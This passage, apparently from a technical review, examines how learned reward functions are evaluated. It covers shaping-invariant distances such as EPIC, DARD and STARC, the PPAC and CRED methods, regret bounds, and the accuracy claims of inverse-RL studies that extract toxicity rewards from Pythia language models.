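Z(s) does not depend on the action, so it drops out of the gradient over actions, and the model's score is the gradient of Q divided by α. Their network outputs a single number, the energy, and they compute the score from it, which ensures that a function with this gradient exists. A network that outputs the score directly could imply circular preferences, with one action better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

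Dropping Z(s) also loses everything that depends only on the state. Ji and colleagues prove that, if the score is exact, the energy ranks the actions within any one state correctly, but comparisons between states include an unknown offset, so the peak of a map drawn from the raw energy would mean very little. The offset is not necessarily potential shaping, so it can also change the optimal policy.

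In two simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to a reward for staying in common states. They then subtracted the average energy over 16 random actions in each state, and agents trained on the corrected signal did almost as well as those trained on a detailed true reward. But Q depends on where actions lead and what the expert does afterwards, so, like the action-bound reward, it may mislead an agent once the environment changes.

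*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) applies the same identity to an already trained diffusion policy and also assumes that the expert follows the exponential rule. If the expert deviates from that rule, both methods will attribute the deviation to the expert's values.

### Planting more than one goal

Experimenters can test more of a learned reward function by using several goals with different values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes of 49 squares with three goals, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The 100 mazes in a set share the same reward and starting square but have different walls. A learned reward that is right only about the best goal predicts the wrong behaviour in mazes where walls block that goal.

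The learner chooses which maze to watch the expert in next. It did as well with 20 trajectories as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. If such a maze has an open layout, an expert with a bonus for randomness moves around it evenly. This shows that the reward is the same on all the ordinary squares the expert can reach, which can't be learned from the position of a peak in the reward.

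*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) uses ten simulated users whose trade-offs are known. Each user has a list of weights, hidden from the learner, and the reward of a route is the weighted sum of its features, such as distance, travel time and climbing. The learner sees pairs of routes and which one the user chose. The method, CRED, maintains a probability distribution over possible weights and draws several very different candidates from it. It finds a good route under each candidate, then asks the user to compare the pair that should reveal the most about the weights. It also redesigns the map, for example by turning grass into gravel, so that the candidates rank routes more differently.

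In one experiment, CRED learned reward weights on a 15 by 15 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the researchers tested those weights on three other grids. Policies based on them earned an average of 0.70% less than the optimum under the true reward, compared with 4.43% less for the best rival method. On street maps from OpenStreetMap, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33%. Tung and colleagues accurately describe the street-map difference as a 97% reduction, but the rival's shortfall was already small, and they report a statistically significant advantage only for the grids.

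The street maps also show why the starting score matters. Policies there already agreed with the optimal one about 90% of the time before the learner asked any questions, because the reward strongly favours reaching the destination whatever the other weights are. A final agreement of 99% or 100% is therefore an improvement of about 10 percentage points.

These simulated users fit CRED's assumptions well. CRED is given the features that matter, and it models choices with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The paper states that it assumes the features are known and that the true weights apply in every environment. The results therefore show that CRED's questions are efficient when its model of the user is right.

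In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the known reward to 25 people by telling them what to prefer. They said that a robot carrying coffee should avoid passing over electronics, and that a delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads. They also warned that grass may waste energy. For each task, participants answered six comparisons with CRED and six with each of two rival methods. With CRED, the median correlation between learned and intended rewards was 0.97 in the coffee task and 0.78 in the delivery task, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the better rival.

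The street instructions did not specify exact weights for the known reward, so the researchers chose −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. A participant could follow the instructions perfectly and still consider asphalt ten times as bad as distance. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 1 may therefore reflect differences between the participants' weights and the researchers'.

### When good scores disagree

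The correlation in the 2026 study compares the two rewards over a grid of feature combinations. If every feature varies independently over an equally wide range, this correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. The cosine can be high even when the learned reward is seriously wrong. For example, the street weights above, with the remaining two terrains at −0.1 each, have a cosine of 0.91 with a learned reward that penalises only asphalt. Yet a robot with the learned reward has no reason to prefer a short route to a long one.

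Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, analysed this problem for studies with simulated users. They divide most of the common measures into two classes. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the true ones. Reward-based measures take the best trajectory under the learned weights and score it with the true weights. In their example, a vehicle trades path length against jerkiness, and the user gives each a weight of 0.5. Two estimates of these weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

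| Estimated weights | Cosine with true weights | Regret on path 1 | Regret on path 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The cosine cannot separate the two estimates. The regret can, but it favours a different estimate on each path.

Error in the learned weights does not reliably predict regret, because a small change in weights may send a robot around the other side of an obstacle, while a large one may leave its route unchanged. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret can be arbitrarily large at any cosine similarity below 1 between the true and estimated weights. For instance, suppose the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the estimates are 0.51 and 0.49, which gives a cosine of 0.9998. One route has costs of 1,000 and 0 on the two features, and another has 0 and 1,030. A planner using the estimates picks the second route, which is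 15 worse under the true weights. Multiplying all the costs by a thousand raises the regret to 15,000, but the loss is still 3% of the total cost, so unlimited regret can occur even when the relative loss is small.

Their other theorem concerns new environments and does use proportions. Even if an estimate scores almost perfectly in the training environment, there can be a test environment in which it earns almost none of the achievable reward.

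To see how often this matters outside worst cases, the researchers drew random weights for three robot tasks and treated each draw as a learned reward function. The correlation between cosine similarity and reward averaged 0.41 to 0.45, and individual cases ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. The correlation between reward in training and test environments averaged 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a driving task and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. These figures may exaggerate the problem for a good learning method, which would make smaller errors than random weights do.

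Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing a learned reward in several environments, perhaps choosing ones likely to expose its errors. CRED's tests on three unseen grids follow the first part of that advice. In Maze2D, Nuti and colleagues looked for each peak in the same maze that supplied the training runs, so the 78% does not show whether an extracted reward would still lead to the goal in a maze with different walls.

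## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Checking only the peak of a reward function leaves most of it untested. An experimenter who knows the true reward can instead compare it with the learned reward on every step an agent might take, and summarise the difference in a single number. The obvious way is to subtract one reward from the other at each step, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

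This gives misleading results even in the five-square maze. The shaped reward ranks all policies as the ground truth does, but is 19.5 away from it. The swapped reward, which sends the robot down the stairs when the dock is closed, is only slightly further away, at 21.2. A reward of zero everywhere is closer than either, at 15, although it gives the robot no reason to go anywhere.

A useful distance has to ignore shaping and scale, which inflate these numbers without affecting what the robot should do. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both, called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

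### Removing the shaping

EPIC begins by converting each reward into a canonical form, which is identical for all shaped versions of the same reward. For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, the canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and next state are random, and M is the average of m over all states. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward for leaving s and m(s) fall by the same amount, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts m(s). The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes a leftover constant.

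Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a kitchen and a hall. It earns 1 for going from the kitchen to the hall and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5. The shaped version below uses a potential of 4 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
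| Hall to kitchen | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

Under the original reward, m is 0.5 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, so M is 0.25. The reward for the step from kitchen to hall becomes 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Under the shaped reward, m is 1.5 for the kitchen and −3 for the hall, so M is −0.75. The reward for the same step becomes 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.375, which is also 0.375.

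### From canonical rewards to a distance

EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution, which the experimenter chooses. A common choice is to record an agent that acts at random. The Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of values gives the distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the correlation ρ unchanged, so the distance doesn't depend on the reward's scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Two unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and are about 0.71 apart, so a distance of 0.7 is about what a random reward would get. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

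Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler measures, on a task in which an agent slides along a line from a random starting position. One correlates the returns of whole runs. It gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state, which varies from run to run. The other uses gradient descent to search for the closest shaped version of a reward. It gave a distance of 0.58 for the same kind of pair, because the search is inaccurate. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

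### Two routes across a grid

One example is a 3-by-3 grid with two rewards, called Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, the optimal policy for both rewards is to walk along the middle row, so training an agent on each would reveal no difference.

Now suppose the agent sometimes slips. Under Cliff, a fall from the middle row reduces the reward by 4, while a detour along the top row reduces it by 1. If the chance of falling on the way across is above one in four, the expected loss from falling exceeds the loss from the detour (ignoring discounting and anything that happens after the fall). Cliff's optimal policy then moves to the top row and differs from Path's.

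The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Gleave and colleagues computed it on the grid without slipping, so EPIC detected a difference that no optimal policy in that grid could show.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. Suppose an agent follows the optimal policy for reward B, but its true reward is A. Its regret is at most

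16 K ‖A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ measures the overall size of reward A. K depends on the coverage distribution. Multiplying the probability of any transition under the coverage distribution by K must give at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. If one of those policies makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

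The bound is very loose. The grid has nine squares and five actions, including staying put, so there are 45 equally weighted transitions and K can be as high as 45. With the grid's discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.27 allows a regret of 19,440 times ‖A‖, but no policy could lose more than about 1,340 times ‖A‖. The actual regret between Path and Cliff without slipping is zero. The bound is still useful in principle, because it means regret must approach zero as the distance does, and it applies to environments with different dynamics as long as the coverage distribution suits them.

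### Learned rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether distance predicts performance in PointMaze, a simulated task from Fu and colleagues in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data based on the true reward. They learned one by regression on the true reward's values, one from preferences between short clips, and two by adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy trained at the same time. One adversarial reward could depend only on the state, and the other could also depend on the action.

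They then trained nine new agents on each reward and scored them with the true reward. They did this in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. The table gives the agents' average returns (closer to zero is better) and each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. The mixed distribution switches at random between the random and expert policies during a run.

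| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
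| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and that order matches the returns in the original maze. The two adversarial rewards did badly even though the policies trained alongside them had done well. Under mixed coverage, the adversarial reward that depends on the action has a correlation of about −0.6 with the true reward, so it tends to be high where the true reward is low.

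The four rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so the final returns show that distance can be used to separate good rewards from terrible ones, but not that it can be used to rank two good ones. In the test maze, agents trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the regression reward, even though the preference reward was further from the true reward. They even did better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the preference reward was easier to learn from. Gleave and colleagues also tested rewards partway through their training and found that distance and regret fell together, which is some evidence that distance also tracks smaller differences in quality.

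### Mirage

The last row of the table shows Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat their own method. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" location, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. That location is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and off the best route to the goal.

A random agent rarely reaches the mirage. Under random coverage, Mirage is 0.017 from the true reward, closer than either of the two good learned rewards, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.9994. Under expert coverage, it looks even closer. But an agent trained on Mirage does reach the mirage, and its return is as bad as that of an agent trained on the worst learned reward.

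Mixed coverage gives a distance of 0.397, which exposes the problem. The expert policy often takes the agent around the wall, and the random policy then makes it wander away from the goal. Mixing the policies worked partly because of where the mirage was. It could still miss a mirage at the end of a long corridor that neither policy was likely to enter. Gleave and colleagues also trained their expert policy on the true reward, so outside benchmarks there may be no expert policy to mix in.

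A wide confidence interval can suggest that a few rare transitions account for most of the estimated distance between two rewards. Under random coverage, the 95% interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. The interval is no help if the samples never include those rare transitions. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a small square away from the goal, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.00003 for Mirage and 0.705 for the good regression reward.

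### DARD and realistic transitions

EPIC has a different problem with learned rewards, because it computes m(s) by pairing s with next states from anywhere in the environment, including ones the agent couldn't reach in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contains such a step, so a learned reward's value for it is arbitrary, and EPIC includes that value in its averages.

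Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow s and s′. It replaces m(s) and m(s′) with averages over those next states. The last term becomes the average reward for going from a successor of s to a successor of s′. These transitions may be slightly unrealistic, but they involve no teleporting. Shaping still cancels, and the final step is the same correlation as before.

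Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on a task where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls, and on a simulated robot arm. The table shows their results for two learned rewards under random coverage. Agents trained on the true reward earned 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm.

| Task and learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
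| Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Arm, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the ball task, EPIC makes two good rewards look almost unrelated to the true one. Wulfe and colleagues confirmed the cause by training another regression reward on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses, which cut the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014. This is an extreme case, because they deliberately gave the ball rewards input features that go wrong on impossible transitions. The arm rewards had no such features, but EPIC still ranked them in the wrong order.

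DARD ranks the reward functions in the right order, but the differences between its distances are hard to interpret. An increase in distance from 0.050 to 0.064 accompanies a fall in return from 82.3 to 32.8, so nobody could pick a safe threshold from these numbers.

DARD also performs badly on PointMaze, where it measures a distance of 0.195 between a reward learned by regression and the true reward, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. The agent moves very little at each step, so the realistic next states have nearly the same reward, and subtracting their average leaves mostly noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment, while EPIC includes impossible transitions, which are meant to cover cases where the dynamics change.

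### STARC and guarantees in both directions

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave. Like DARD, these distances depend on the environment's dynamics. They remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping, divide each reward by its size, and measure the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy, compute its value V(s) in each state under the given reward, and use

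C(R)(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In the five-square maze, suppose the fixed policy is to go straight to the dock. Under the ground truth, V is 9 at the start and 10 at the junction. The canonical reward is therefore −0.9 for waiting, 0 for each of the two steps to the dock, −5 for the socket and −20 for the stairwell. The action-bound reward has exactly these values, and the shaped reward has the same canonical form, so both are at distance 0 from the ground truth. The swapped reward has −20 for the socket and −5 for the stairwell, which puts it 1.03 away on a scale from 0 to 2.

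A STARC distance between rewards A and B is zero if and only if they rank all policies the same way in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Switching to a policy that B ranks at least as high as the current one may lower the return under A. The regret is this loss as a share of the gap in return between A's best and worst policies. The largest possible regret is at most a constant times the distance and at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

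EPIC has neither property. Its regret bound depends on the size of the reward, which shaping with a large potential can increase without changing any policy's regret. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and they prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret measured this way. EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank policies identically under any dynamics, such as the earlier pair that assign 1 and 0.5 to two outcomes of one action. Skalse and colleagues also criticise DARD because it has no proven regret bound, and they show that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it.

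STARC is precise about one environment, which is a disadvantage if the environment changes. The action-bound reward is at distance 0 in the original maze but has a regret of 18 once the side corridors are crossed. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, which works if somebody knows those dynamics.

The main experiment compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC. The choice of how to measure size also mattered. Using absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one unsuitable combination lowered the correlation for an EPIC variant to 0.052. The environments were small enough for exact calculations,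 so the results test the definitions but not how well the distances can be estimated in a large environment.

The distance between two reward functions is difficult to estimate. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct answer is 0. They suggest that random errors can only increase the estimated distance. The estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order, with the negative of the true reward furthest away at 1.71.

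### PPAC and automatically ranked policies

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward for comparison. Wang, Ou and colleagues replace this second reward with a ranking of policies in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026). Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) requires pairs of trajectories that start in the same state, with one preferred to the other. It assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from an expert who is optimal under the unknown true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from a single worse policy.

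PPAC uses the preferred trajectories to estimate how valuable each action is to the expert, and trains a policy to copy the rejected ones. It then improves this policy in small steps until it behaves like the expert. If the value estimates are exact, each step produces a better policy under the true reward, so the policies are produced in order from worst to best. The evaluator runs several of them in the environment, scores the runs with the candidate reward, and calculates the rank correlation between the order given by these scores and the order in which the policies were produced. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

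Wang and colleagues tested five rewards on DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent needs a key to reach its goal, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They also estimated STARC distances, which required the true reward as an input.

| Candidate reward | STARC distance, DoorKey | STARC distance, HalfCheetah | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
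| Shaped | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | 1.60 | 1.89 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranks the rewards in the intended order on both tasks. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives a perfect score to every reward except the constant and random ones. The estimated STARC distances are wrong for the shaped reward on both tasks, and on HalfCheetah they place this harmless reward further from the true reward than a reward with a second goal.

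The PPAC results come from hand-made rewards and experts trained on the true reward, so they fit the method's assumptions. The constant reward contains no information about which policy is better, but it probably scored −0.94 rather than near 0 because better policies finish DoorKey sooner and collect the constant fewer times.

PPAC would also miss the error in the swapped reward if the preferred runs in the five-square maze went to the dock and the rejected ones to the socket. The intermediate policies would mix the two destinations, and the swapped reward would rank them all correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence only about the behaviour the trajectories cover.

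### What a distance is worth without the true reward

When the true reward is unavailable, a reference reward can sometimes take its place. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from a learned reward to the true reward is at most the learned reward's distance to the reference plus the reference's distance to the true reward. This supports the benchmark references that Gleave and colleagues suggest. A designer could query the true reward enough times to build a reference once, then check every new learned reward against it with little extra effort.

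The two errors add up quickly. Suppose the reference has a correlation of 0.95 with the truth, and a learned reward has a correlation of 0.95 with the reference. Each distance is 0.158, so the learned reward could be 0.316 from the truth, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.8. That distance is greater than the one between Path and Cliff. Someone also has to establish how accurate the reference is, using the same coverage distribution, and they can't do this by comparing it with more learned rewards.

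Gleave and colleagues also suggest trusting large clusters of learned rewards, but they offer no experiment to support this. A simple model shows how the suggestion can fail when all the methods share an error. In the model, each canonical learned reward is the sum of the true reward, the shared error, and an error of its own. These parts are uncorrelated, the true reward has a variance of 1, and each individual error has a variance of 0.05.

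| | No common error | Common error with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two learned rewards | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Distance from each learned reward to the truth | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The shared error brings the learned rewards closer together, but they are now about as far from the true reward as Mirage was under mixed coverage. Adding more methods doesn't help, because even the average of infinitely many would be 0.38 from the true reward.

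Different methods can easily make the same error. The maze robot described earlier mistakenly goes to the stairwell more often than the socket. Given enough recordings of it, every method that assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly rank the stairwell above the socket. A method with a better model of the robot's mistakes would rank them correctly, but it would look like the outlier.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two learned rewards are 0.5 apart, the triangle inequality guarantees that at least one is 0.25 or more from the true reward, whatever that is. With EPIC, however, some of the distance may come from arbitrary values on impossible transitions, as it did with the bouncing balls. Clusters can also reduce the work of inspection. Gleave and colleagues suggest examining one reward in a cluster with interpretability methods, then using the regret bound to extend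 the findings to the others.

A team that wants to replace the reward behind a deployed system can also measure the distance between the old and new rewards before switching. Because the bound is symmetric, if the distance is small enough and the coverage is adequate, each reward's optimal policy will lose little under the other reward. However, any fault in the old reward probably remains in the new one. A large distance shows that something has changed, but the change may be the improvement the team wanted.

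Logs from the deployed system are the easiest source of transitions for this comparison, but they are a poor choice on their own. They come from a policy trained on the old reward, so they resemble the expert coverage under which Mirage was only 0.00005 from the true reward. A new reward with a similar flaw would look almost identical to the old one on those logs. The bound also requires coverage of the transitions that the optimal policy for the new reward would make, so the team would need to train that policy in a simulator and add its runs to the comparison.

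## Checking an extracted reward against labels and classifiers

Researchers who extract rewards from language models and image generators usually take a set of texts or images, label each one good or bad, and count how often the extracted reward agrees with the labels. They rarely measure a distance like EPIC or STARC. Accuracy is easier to interpret than a distance, but its meaning depends on who or what assigned the labels.

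Suppose a developer uses a toxicity classifier to train a language model to write less offensive text, and a researcher then extracts a reward from the model's outputs. People might use any of three references as the "ground truth":

- The classifier's scores are the reward that trained the model, so agreement with them is evidence that the method recovered it.
- Human labels record whether people find a text toxic. Agreement with them shows that the reward detects toxicity, whatever the model's training rewarded.
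- The record of which model wrote each text shows only whether the reward can tell the trained model from the original.

An extracted reward can correctly match a comment's label but disagree with the classifier it is supposed to recover. In one experiment, the comment "Stop changing things on Fatal1ty's Wikipage, you prick" is labelled toxic. The classifier gave it 1.28, on the non-toxic side of zero, while one extracted reward gave it −8.74, on the toxic side.

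### A task with two lists of adjectives

That comment comes from *Insights from the Inverse* by Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), who began with a much simpler task. They wrote 500 short sentences, half toxic and half harmless, that each describe something with one adjective, and trained a small language model on them. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of about 0.5 for a harmless adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one. Toxic outputs fell from 151 in 500 to none.

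The reward function was extracted from pairs of outputs, each with a harmless output from the trained model and a toxic one from the earlier version, by fitting it to score the harmless output higher. It was then used to classify all 500 original sentences.

The reward had a precision of 0.734 (the share of sentences it placed in a class that belonged there) and a recall of 0.916 (the share of that class it identified). With 250 sentences in each class, it must have correctly identified 229 members of one class and wrongly added 83 from the other, whose remaining 167 it classified correctly. Its accuracy was therefore (229 + 167)/500, or 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

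The paper also reports a Kendall's tau of 0.40. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, this is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered differently. The true reward included random noise, and even a function that separated the classes perfectly would average only about 0.50 against it. This is because about half of all pairs are within a single class, such as two harmless sentences, and their order was random. A score of 0.40 then means ordering correctly about 90% of the mixed pairs, which have one sentence from each class. If the researchers instead compared the scores with the plain labels and used the standard correction for ties, the maximum is 0.71, and 0.40 means ordering 78% of the mixed pairs correctly.

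### Extracting a reward from Pythia

The main experiment used 2,000 real comments from the Jigsaw toxicity data set, half of them labelled toxic, and two Pythia models, which are small open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Joselowitz and colleagues trained each model by reinforcement learning, using a neural toxicity classifier as the reward. The extracted reward for a text o has the form

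R(o) = w · h(o) + b

where h(o) is a list of numbers that the original language model computes from the text, and the method learns the weights w and the constant b. The method is max-margin IRL, which uses a largest-margin criterion like Ng and Russell's. If x is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative. A gap of 3 in the right direction therefore lowers the loss by 3, while the same gap in the wrong direction raises it by 6.

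The paper's headline accuracies are 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model, "slightly outperforming" the classifier, but the abstract gives only "up to 85%". The test set has 500 comments, so any single accuracy measured on it must be a multiple of 0.2%. Neither headline figure is, so they may be averages or come from a different set of comments.

An appendix gives results on the 500 test comments, including the 84.6% that is probably the figure in the abstract. The table shows these results, along with figures for the classifier and for a reward extracted after a training run that failed to reduce toxicity. Some entries are calculated from the reported percentages.

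| | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments passed | Accuracy on labels | Agreement with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M reward | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% | about 75% |
| 410M reward | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| 70M reward, failed training | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Classifier | about 69% | about 98% | 83.4% | 100% |

### When a copy beats the original

Two systems scored on the same labels can differ in accuracy only because of items on which they disagree. If an extracted reward scores k percentage points higher than the classifier, the two must disagree on at least k% of the items. An exact copy would repeat the classifier's mistakes and get the same accuracy, so higher accuracy is evidence against exact recovery, although it may be useful to someone who only wants a toxicity detector.

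The actual disagreement can be much larger than k. The 410M reward and the classifier differ by only 1.2 points in accuracy on the test comments, but they disagree on 140 of them (28%). The reward is right on 73 of these and the classifier on 67. Tossing a coin 140 times would give a split at least that uneven about two times in three, so these results don't show that the reward is better. But with this much disagreement, the reward isn't a close copy of the classifier, at least when used to classify comments. It repeats only 10 of the classifier's 83 mistakes.

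An agreement of 72% is also only about eight points higher than a reward can get by treating every comment as non-toxic. The reward from the failed run does this and agrees with the classifier on 64.2% of comments, because the classifier labels that share non-toxic. Label accuracy and classifier agreement can rank rewards differently. The 70M reward is ten points less accurate than the 410M reward on the labels, but agrees with the classifier slightly more often.

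Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of cut-off. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the constant b cancels out and training doesn't set it. Yet the accuracy test treats anything that scores below zero as toxic. For example, removing the insult from the comment about the Wikipage raises its score under the 410M reward from −8.74 to −2.27, which is the right direction, but the harmless version still counts as toxic.

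On the test set, the 410M reward scores 303 comments below zero, and the classifier scores 179 below zero. Lowering the reward's cut-off so that it also selects 179 comments could remove up to 124 of the 140 disagreements. This shift is as harmless as potential shaping if the reward is used only to choose between complete texts, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change which text scores higher.

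A rank correlation between the reward and the classifier's scores would avoid this problem, since it needs no cut-off. Joselowitz and colleagues tracked several correlations for the 70M model over 30 rounds of extraction. Accuracy generally rose, while the correlations stayed fairly low and unstable, so the cut-off probably isn't the only problem, at least for the smaller model.

### How the labels get in

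An extraction method is supposed to learn about the reward from the trained model's behaviour, but in this experiment it also used toxicity labels. The method pairs non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one, which requires sorting the outputs by toxicity first. For the Pythia models, each round of extraction drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, the same size as the labelled training set. A function fitted to such pairs could learn to detect toxicity even if the trained model's behaviour contained no information about its reward.

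Holding out test comments doesn't solve this. The 500 test comments were separate from the 1,500 used for training, so the reward could not have memorised them, but the sorting had already supplied the distinction that the test measures. The adjective task has a further weakness because the researchers scored the reward on the whole data set. That data set did include adjectives that neither model had produced, so the test partly measures generalisation.

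The failed training runs are evidence that the extracted reward depends on the language model's behaviour as well as the labels. In those runs, the model's outputs were about as toxic after training as before. The reward extracted from the 70M model scored a polite notice about deleting an article at 424.20 and an abusive comment at 425.69. The reward from the 410M model caught only 18.4% of toxic comments. If the labels alone had been enough, these rewards should have worked better. A more direct control would be to fit the same function to labelled comments without a trained model and measure how much of the 84.6% remained.

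These failures also show that a common robustness check can mislead. Joselowitz and colleagues added random noise to the reward scores and measured how much the classifications changed. The classifications hardly changed in the failed runs because the scores were so far from zero, and a reward that gives every text a score of 424 would pass the check for the same reason.

Labels can also affect the result by helping researchers choose which run to report. When the researchers repeated the extraction with identical settings, accuracies ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the 70M model, and from about 30% to 70% for the 410M model. An accuracy of 30% on a balanced set is worse than guessing and suggests that the reward mostly prefers toxic text. The researchers say they found their best rewards only after many attempts, with no consistent pattern in which attempts succeeded. An auditor without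 labels would need another way to tell a good reward from a nearly reversed one.

None of this is a problem if the aim is to build a reward rather than recover one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IRL to train separate reward models for different kinds of harm, with a balanced safety data set covering seven categories as the demonstrations. Its designers specify what they want by choosing the examples, but that choice would weaken a claim to have discovered what an existing model was trained to do.

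### A probability distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes two continuations of each prompt, one from a detoxified model and one from the original, and treats the first as preferred, without sorting the outputs by toxicity. To address the variation between runs, the method keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

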